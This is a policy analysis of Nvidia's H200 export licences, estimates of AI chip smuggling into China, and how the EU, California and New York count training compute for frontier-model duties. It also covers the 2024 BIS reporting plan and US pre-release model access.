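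McGuire's point about proof applies more to prosecutions than to licences. BIS can refuse an application without proving that the applicant lied, because the review is discretionary and an official can reject supply data as unconvincing. The same discretion can also favour exporters. CNAS notes that the administration can change the rule at any time or approve exports above the limit, and calls the rule a statement of current policy more than a hard constraint. If officials have already decided to allow sales, the information they review matters less than it seems.

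CNAS concedes that the American lead will grow if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, which would reduce the harm from H200 sales but not remove it.

The rule requires exporters to describe how Chinese buyers screen their own customers, so that the Chinese military cannot use the chips remotely. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect companies such as Alibaba to report customers when the Communist Party wants otherwise. McGuire noted that the US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. US officials approved Tencent anyway, along with Alibaba, ByteDance and seven others. They already knew about the listing, whatever Nvidia told them or exporters certified, so the approval points to a preference officials shared with Nvidia, or to a bargain with Beijing, rather than to a lack of information.

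### Licences, shipments and the defence bill

By November 2026, AsiaOne reported, Beijing was also restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong while it withheld approval, according to the same report. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia had told investors in August to assume no licensed sales, but it made $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not explain why the company then stopped shipping.

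These figures are hard to reconcile. If all ten approved buyers received 10,000 chips each, the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter would come to $24,000 a chip, which is plausible. At that price, the 600,000 chips in storage would be worth $14.4 billion, six times those sales. Nvidia may not have recorded them as sold, or may have recorded some in other quarters, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high. Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China for export control purposes, so which explanation is correct also affects how much of its allowance Nvidia has used. BIS can check this against its licence and customs records, but outsiders cannot.

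The halt also weakens the argument that a ban would only hand the market to Huawei, because China was turning the chips away while they were legal. Beijing may have been confident that Huawei could supply enough chips, or willing to accept a shortage now in return for a stronger industry later. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. If he is right, Nvidia's sales depended on Beijing's decisions at least as much as on Washington's.

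Congress has meanwhile moved to take part of the decision away from BIS. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three export-control measures aimed at China that lawmakers moved to include, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

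Scott's was the last approval that the measures needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of early December, Congress had not yet voted on the final bill. Faisal describes the contents:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
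| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce write rules for keeping track of exported advanced AI chips, either by their location or through checks on inventory |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own controls |

Nvidia had much less success against these measures than it had a year earlier, when it lobbied with White House backing and Congress left out the GAIN AI Act. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks reminded Huang of that campaign and asked why Nvidia now claimed to support the legislation. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Congress could learn about as much about chips from Nvidia as before, but the company's standing had fallen after the smuggling investigations and Huang's resignation over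 allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. This suggests that access and political support mattered more to the 2025 result than expertise did, although members of Congress may also have been reacting to the H200 sales themselves.

Nvidia has also made it harder to argue that tracking is impractical. CNAS reported in January that the company had developed technology that could begin to verify a chip's location. On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The announcement may have been a sincere response to smuggling, or an attempt to get lawmakers to adopt a system Nvidia already runs. In either case, officials who rely on the software would depend on Nvidia to tell them where its chips are.

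The Blackwell ban would need very little information from companies, because no certificate about supply or customers could change the outcome while it lasted. The H200 would stay under the January rule, but Congress could object to a licence. A committee would have 30 days to judge the exporter's figures on American shipments and delivery times, with fewer chip specialists than BIS has.

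## Estimates of chip smuggling to China

Licence records cover only the chips that companies sell to China legally. Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that arrive by diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country the rules forbid. Throughout 2025 Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion, while outside researchers estimated that smugglers had probably moved more than 100,000 chips in one year. In December 2026 Huang, who had returned as chief executive, told the Senate that smuggling was happening.

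### Nvidia's denials

On 17 May 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that nobody could slip a Grace Blackwell system weighing nearly two tons into a backpack, and that customers police themselves because they want to keep buying. The weight argument applies only to Nvidia's largest products. Smugglers reportedly prefer eight-chip servers, which are easier to move (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*).

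Public evidence already suggested that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China. C4ADS (2024), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, had searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers of the chips. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. If these audits had found every server in place, the results would have been much stronger evidence against smuggling than the weight of a Blackwell system.

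When Huang made his denial in May 2025, the US government was already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department had opened the investigation in 2024, and in the month of the denial it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singapore police.

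Nvidia continued to deny that it had evidence of smuggling. It did so in October 2025, in response to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. In December, when Bloomberg reported a gap in Megaspeed's stock, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company had found no evidence of diversion, according to a summary of the story on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have been in transit or in storage.

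That December Nvidia also said it had received no tips about smugglers building "phantom datacenters" to deceive it, then dismantling and rebuilding them elsewhere, and called such smuggling far-fetched. But six months earlier, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) had described a similar case, drawing on a 2024 investigation by The Information. A Malaysian broker helped a Chinese company set up a shell company with its own website, and rented data-centre space to hold about 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia's staff inspected them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. The smugglers rented the data centre instead of building one, so Nvidia's statement may have been literally true.

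### How outsiders estimated the number

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get hundreds, or at most a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. In a June 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist, who also wrote the 2023 report, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

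Most of that figure comes from multiplying the number of vendors in China by their average sales. In what Grunewald and Fist considered the main smuggling route, small shell companies buy chips from resellers abroad and pass them to these vendors. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors, and the researchers' own search of Chinese marketplaces found a similar number, so they allowed for 38 to 150. They assumed that each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In a simplified version of their model, middle values such as 75 vendors and 130 chips a month give 117,000 chips a year. The sales figure causes most of the uncertainty, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom, compared with about four times for the number of vendors.

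Grunewald and Fist's model also includes a route in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send at least 40 percent of them to China. They put the chance that this route mattered in 2024 at only 20 percent.

As a separate check, the researchers counted 132 online listings for restricted chips. Multiplying that number by the average stock sellers claimed gives about 100,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and the researchers treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

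Grunewald and Fist concede that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated its difficulties. They also want tougher enforcement, which a high estimate supports, so an official has reason to discount their estimate, as well as Nvidia's denials. But they published their assumptions and code, so an official who thinks a typical vendor sold 40 chips a month can redo the simplified calculation and get an estimate of 36,000 chips.

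Epoch AI's estimate covers the period to the end of 2025 and is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. One half of its model adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts that total because most of the allegations are unproven, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion. It based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to smuggling. The other half of the model counts vendors and their sales, much as Grunewald and Fist did.

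| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

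Epoch AI's middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The last three estimates agree fairly well, though partly because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of vendors that year.

Shipping records document far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The same study found that Chinese universities paid roughly $30,000 a chip. At that price, the shipments would amount to about 450 chips.

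### Prosecutions

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company. They explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that they believe at least half of the total did. Huang's first denial came in mid-May 2025, though the charges do not imply that Nvidia knew about those shipments.

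Huang's public remarks changed after the Super Micro charges. Shortly before the 2026 Computex trade show in Taiwan, he urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance (Techstrong IT, *Nvidia CEO Huang urges Super Micro to tighten export compliance*, 2026). By November the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If neither case held up, the total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 30,000. The US government has announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of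 Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). If the allegations are true, Megaspeed used the cloud-company route that Grunewald and Fist had thought unlikely to matter in 2024.

### Huang's testimony

On 1 December 2026 Huang told two House committees in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, as saying that Huang agreed after 11 hours of questions that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling.

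Two days later Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a reason, testifying that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres Nvidia "got the impression" that the company did not want it to look at some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that the testimony was the first time he had publicly acknowledged Nvidia's concerns about the company.

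So when Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he knew that US officials suspected a major customer, Megaspeed, of diverting chips. An investigation does not prove diversion. Huang told Senator Elizabeth Warren that his denial "was not a lie" because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He says Nvidia followed the export rules and cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

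The government had also been slow to share what it knew. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. Nvidia says that BIS never sent one about Megaspeed or put the company on the Entity List, and that Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed voluntarily. Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia was free to keep selling to it until June 2025.

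In March 2026 Warren and Senator Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's denials had misled the officials who licensed chip sales to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*, they wrote that reporting at the time had contradicted the denials. But Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for at least a year before BIS relaxed its H200 policy in January 2026, so BIS had its own reasons to doubt the denials. They are more likely to have influenced people who had not seen BIS's files, such as members of Congress, or to have given officials who already favoured the sales a statement to quote.

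Nvidia also tried to speak to the investigators. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary, an unnamed Commerce official told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025 and said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler then told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If this account is right, Nvidia's access to senior officials did not get it a meeting with the investigators.

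### Why a seller may prefer not to know

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to server makers, which sell the servers to data centres directly or through distributors and resellers. It has little chance of following a few dozen chips through several resellers. But it often negotiates large orders together with the server maker and the buyer, and sometimes inspects the site. Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Nvidia's argument that it cannot control the supply chain is therefore stronger for the small vendors on the main smuggling route Grunewald and Fist describe than for a customer whose data centres it had visited.

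American law gives chip sellers little reason to look harder for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist explain that an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

A hypothetical example shows how a seller can profit from not knowing where its chips go. Suppose a seller expects a profit of 100 from an order and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the customer will send the chips to China. An audit costing 3 would show whether the customer will do so. If the law punishes only sellers who know, a seller that skips the audit keeps the full 100, while one that audits has to refuse the order 30 percent of the time and earns 67 on average. To make the audit worthwhile, the seller would have to expect to pay an average of more than 110 in fines each time it unknowingly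 supplied a smuggler. If the authorities caught one case in four, the fine would have to exceed 440.

These numbers change if other buyers are waiting. A seller that refuses a suspicious order can sell the same chips to someone else, so the audit costs it only 3, and a fine of just over 40 is enough. Nvidia's chips have been scarce for much of this period, so it would have lost little by turning away a suspicious customer. Nvidia also has its own reasons to prevent smuggling, which it has called a burden on its business. Grunewald and Fist warned in 2025 that widespread smuggling might lead BIS to extend its controls to the countries that smugglers ship through, and the November 2026 rule did extend them to parts of Southeast Asia.

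A December 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a violation as "knowing" when a company fails to investigate warning signs. Ignoring a warning would become riskier, but a company could still avoid collecting information that might contain one. BIS cannot easily collect that information itself. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

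### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power over the internet from data centres abroad. Megaspeed's customers include the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. In April 2026 Epoch AI described such rentals as generally legal, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. Its 660,000 figure excludes rentals, so it understates how much American computing power Chinese companies could use. Nvidia's denials of diversion did not cover rentals either.

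To enforce BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies, officials need to know who is using a chip, whereas enforcing a ban on shipments requires knowing where it is. Evidence of its users is in the data centre's customer and payment records. Even a location check built into the chip would show only that it was in Malaysia, as declared. A Chinese company used a shell company to buy the 2,400 H100s, and if one rented chips the same way, an honest operator could wrongly certify that it has no Chinese customers.

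The rule may also increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips have more reason to buy them illegally. In 2025, while the US government was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

### What the denials were worth

Nvidia's denials of smuggling gave officials little more information than silence would have. The value of a company's claim that it has found "no evidence" depends on how hard it looked. Nvidia had counted the servers in Megaspeed's data centres, and BIS could have compared that count with the import records. A regulator that treats silence as bad news could also ask any company that reports no evidence how many sites it inspected and how many chips it could not locate.

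Nvidia may have had a good reason to keep its concerns about Megaspeed private, because a public statement could have warned the company while investigators were gathering evidence. That would justify declining to comment, but Nvidia issued denials. The public didn't learn why Nvidia had stopped the sales until about 18 months afterward, when lawmakers had already questioned Huang under oath. Commerce's request for sales records may have worked much faster, since Nvidia blocked Megaspeed within about a month of receiving it, though Nvidia's own inspections could also explain the block.

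Huang's testimony supports the outside researchers' claim that smuggling was happening, but it includes no number of chips, so the median estimate of 140,000 remains untested. The CNAS range is too wide for BIS to work out how many inspectors it needs. But even the low end of 10,000 chips was reason enough for officials to ask Nvidia for its data in 2025. A published estimate also gives a company a reason to release its own figures if it knows the estimate is far too high. Nvidia could not have released figures for chips that passed through several resellers, so its failure to offer a competing number is weak evidence about those chips. It did have a count for Megaspeed, and explaining the missing 50,000 chips would have supported its denial.

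## What AI labs and data-centre operators report about computing power

Nvidia could at least visit Megaspeed's data centres and count the servers, but nobody outside an AI developer can easily count the operations used to train its models. The European Union, California and New York nevertheless all make legal duties depend on the developer's own count.

### Thresholds in the EU, California and New York

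Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications). Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended the state's RAISE Act to use the same threshold. Both states reserve the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

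| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What a developer over the line must tell the government | Its estimated count and how it made the estimate | Safety incidents; for large developers, summaries of risks from using the model internally | The same, plus large developers' owners and contacts |
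| What it may tell | Evidence that the model should not count as a systemic risk | Its count | Its count |
| What it need not tell | Computation on the Commission's list of exclusions | Its count | Its count, unless the state adds that duty by rule |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

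California requires a developer to publish the languages its model supports, but not the number of operations used to train it. The state also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but the ban does not mention the number of operations. A developer that wrongly put its model below 10^26 operations would file nothing, and the state would have no figure to check.

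Outsiders can check the revenue test more easily than the tests in earlier bills. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to the California State Assembly. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act left the same assessment to "the person doing the training". Both states ended up with a test that does not depend on the developer's estimate of its costs.

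According to another analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers also dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030 to address opponents' concerns. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought New York's bill closer to California's. Neither change depended on facts that only developers knew, so political bargaining explains them better than information capture does.

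### A worked count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the number of computing operations. In one, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The Commission puts an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed the chips would perform 2.56 × 10^25 operations, but no training run keeps them at full speed.

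| Utilisation | Operations | Position under the EU's line |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | Below |
| 39% | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the line |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Above |
| 66% | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above |

With ten times as many chips, the same utilisation percentages would determine whether the model crossed the American threshold. An outsider might learn the number of chips and the length of the run from a press release or satellite photographs of the site, but utilisation comes from the developer's own measurements. An outsider who assumed 30 percent utilisation when the true figure was 66 percent would count less than half of the operations.

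The Commission also had to guess utilisation. To choose a separate, lower threshold for which models count as general-purpose, it estimated the computation used to train eight small models. For two of them, it took the chip-hours from published documents and assumed 50 percent utilisation.

In the second method, the developer multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training) by the tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The formula suits only some model designs, but outsiders can use it whenever a developer publishes both figures.

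Developers may choose any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 without having to notify anyone. Behn and colleagues found that German banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when a low estimate saved the bank money. An understatement of 22 percent would fit inside the Commission's margin. The margin is reasonable, since developers must often estimate before training ends, and it matters only for models near the notification threshold. Developers must also document their assumptions, which an inspector can then test.

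### Which computation counts

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical developer.

| Activity | Operations | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the main run on a large body of text | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning afterwards | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
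| Generating private synthetic data, including samples it threw away | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate | 2 × 10^25 | No |

The counted computation totals 1.05 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. All the computation the developer used comes to more than three times that threshold. The developer could get back under the threshold, without training any less, by making the synthetic data public. The computation used to generate that data would then no longer count, and the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24.

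How a developer labels its computation also affects how much it must count. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. If it runs a failed experiment in generating data and discards the results, it need not count any of that computation. Someone would have to read the developer's internal records to tell a failed experiment from a discarded batch.

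The exclusion for teacher models leaves the largest gap, because a company could train a very large model, never release it, and sell a smaller one that learned from it. The EU partly closes this gap by treating any model that matches the most advanced ones as a systemic risk, however much computing power its training used, and by letting the Commission designate models on its own initiative. Officials in California and New York cannot designate models this way. Both states count the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data, failed runs or teacher models, so each developer must interpret the definitions for itself.

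### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing power used in training before the main run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar trigger, the point at which a developer commits resources to pretraining, in a study for the Commission published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and give its estimate to two significant figures. One that expects to stay below it must keep monitoring for as long as the model is in use, since later training can push the total over the threshold.

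A developer can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk. It must show that the model is not among the most advanced, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. It cannot rely on its safety measures, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and later finds that the developer's information was substantially incomplete or misleading, it can reverse the decision.

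Under this arrangement, the developer chooses which evidence to submit but gains nothing by withholding it, because a developer that submits weak evidence keeps its duties. This is much as the theory of verifiable disclosure recommends. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper with the final guidelines, found that the Commission expanded its account of how developers can contest the classification, and that developers bear the burden of rebutting the presumption. The final guidelines also state explicitly that notification may come before training ends, which the consultation paper had not covered in detail. These changes clarified the rule but did not relax it for developers.

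### Who chose the numbers

European lawmakers first wrote the AI Act around the uses of AI systems. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, they added the compute thresholds when large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE criticises the reliance on a single number. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which California and New York later used too.

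The data behind these thresholds came mostly from public sources. When BIS wrote a reporting rule around the 10^26 figure in 2024, it cited Epoch AI's public list of large models to show that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". According to the European Commission (2025), a European pool of outside experts worked on how to classify models between September 2024 and June 2025 and informed the guidelines. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the Erben study. But outside estimates depend on what developers publish. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, had to use Epoch AI's estimates to compare models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 with California's threshold.

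The best-documented change to a number is the increase in the lower EU threshold, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission raised it to 10^23 operations after the public consultation. It explained that several of the small models behind the earlier figure came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. Developers gained from the change, but anyone can check the explanation. The Commission published the figures it used, though not the models' names, and seven of the eight models in the revised list used about 10^23 operations or more.

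Companies have also pushed to raise the main threshold. One industry submission to the Commission in mid-2025 proposed raising it to 10^26 soon, on the grounds that 10^25 would catch less capable models than lawmakers had intended. This may be right, since computing gets cheaper and more developers cross a fixed threshold each year. The July 2025 guidelines still used 10^25, which the Commission can change only through a separate legal act. Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews of the threshold, and California will require annual reviews from 2027. Its Department of Technology must advise on the definitions, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

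Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators can't gather the information they would need to write detailed rules on new technology, and that large technology companies will shape such rules. The compute thresholds support the first claim more than the second. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability and chose it partly because developers can estimate it easily. With better data on what models can do, it might have chosen a different test. Another report in the same collection as the Erben study proposes identifying the most advanced models by their scores on a range of benchmarks. Officials could run many of those benchmarks themselves, and would then rely less on what developers report.

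### Computation after pretraining

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute was the best first filter for choosing which models to examine, partly because outsiders can verify it. They can estimate the compute used in pretraining fairly well from the number of parameters and tokens, but the compute used in reinforcement learning depends on the number and length of the answers the model generated during training, which few developers publish. As developers use a larger share of their compute after pretraining, outside estimates become less reliable and regulators depend more on the developers' own counts.

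A developer can also use the extra computation when people run the model, by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of computation. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that works this way. This hundredfold difference is a possibility rather than a measurement, but it would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. *Beyond Training* also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe other ways to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models. The Commission partly prevents this by requiring developers to count the computation used to produce any model weights they build on.

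*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for identifying models at the training stage. A regulator that knew how much computation customers used, and what the model achieved with it, would probably add a rule on how models are used. Only developers and cloud companies have that data now.

### The American reporting plan of 2024

For about a year, the US government collected this kind of information directly from AI companies. An October 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training and safety tests. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, and that September it proposed requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024).

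Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any large computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS defined a large cluster as one with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and safety testing. Companies would have had 30 days to answer these and seven days to answer each follow-up. Because BIS would have set the questions, companies could not have limited their answers to favourable information.

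BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The California and New York laws include no such rule, although the industry usually counts this way. The BIS plan was looser than the state laws about separate training runs. It applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run was large enough. Under the state laws, the two add up to 1.3 × 10^26, and the model is covered.

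BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits, a wide range for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. It may have been protecting confidential answers, since the Defense Production Act, which authorized the survey, restricts publication. Officials, but not the public, could have used the reports to judge whether the limits were set at the right level.

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, and BIS never adopted the reporting rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* also describes the order as repealed. BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and an older executive order, so the government probably kept the legal power to run another survey. The Republican platform had promised the repeal before the 2024 election, so officials' existing political preference explains it better than anything companies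 told them, though some companies probably welcomed the result. The government lost data that would have helped it check claims about every later threshold.

### Writing the EU code of practice

Developers above the EU's threshold have to show that they manage the risks, and most do so by following a code of practice. The Commission published the code in July 2025, after independent chairs had led about 1,000 participants through several drafts. The developers the code would apply to also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, objected in April 2025 that other groups had much less access.

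Companies' access was therefore unequal by design, partly to obtain information that only the developers had, such as how long a safety test takes and which tests they could run before a release. The drafts also changed in a way that companies could welcome. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess, and the third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider. But there was a legal argument for this change, because the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate. Attributing the change to the workshops would require the minutes and the companies' written comments.

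PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate, so it has to explain more than a signatory does. If the Commission had tested advanced models itself before drafting the code, it could have judged claims about feasibility without relying on the companies, but it would still have needed their view of the costs.

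### Access to American models before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The law does not require developers to tell the government anything, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But officials can press developers in other ways. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

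Access to a model is more useful to the government than a count of operations, because officials can test the model's capabilities directly. They may still not see what the developer found in its own tests, and 30 days is short for testing a model with many uses. Outsiders cannot judge how well the framework works. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on it. If officials relied on the developers to choose the tests, or dropped a test after a company objected, no public record would show it.

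### What data-centre operators report

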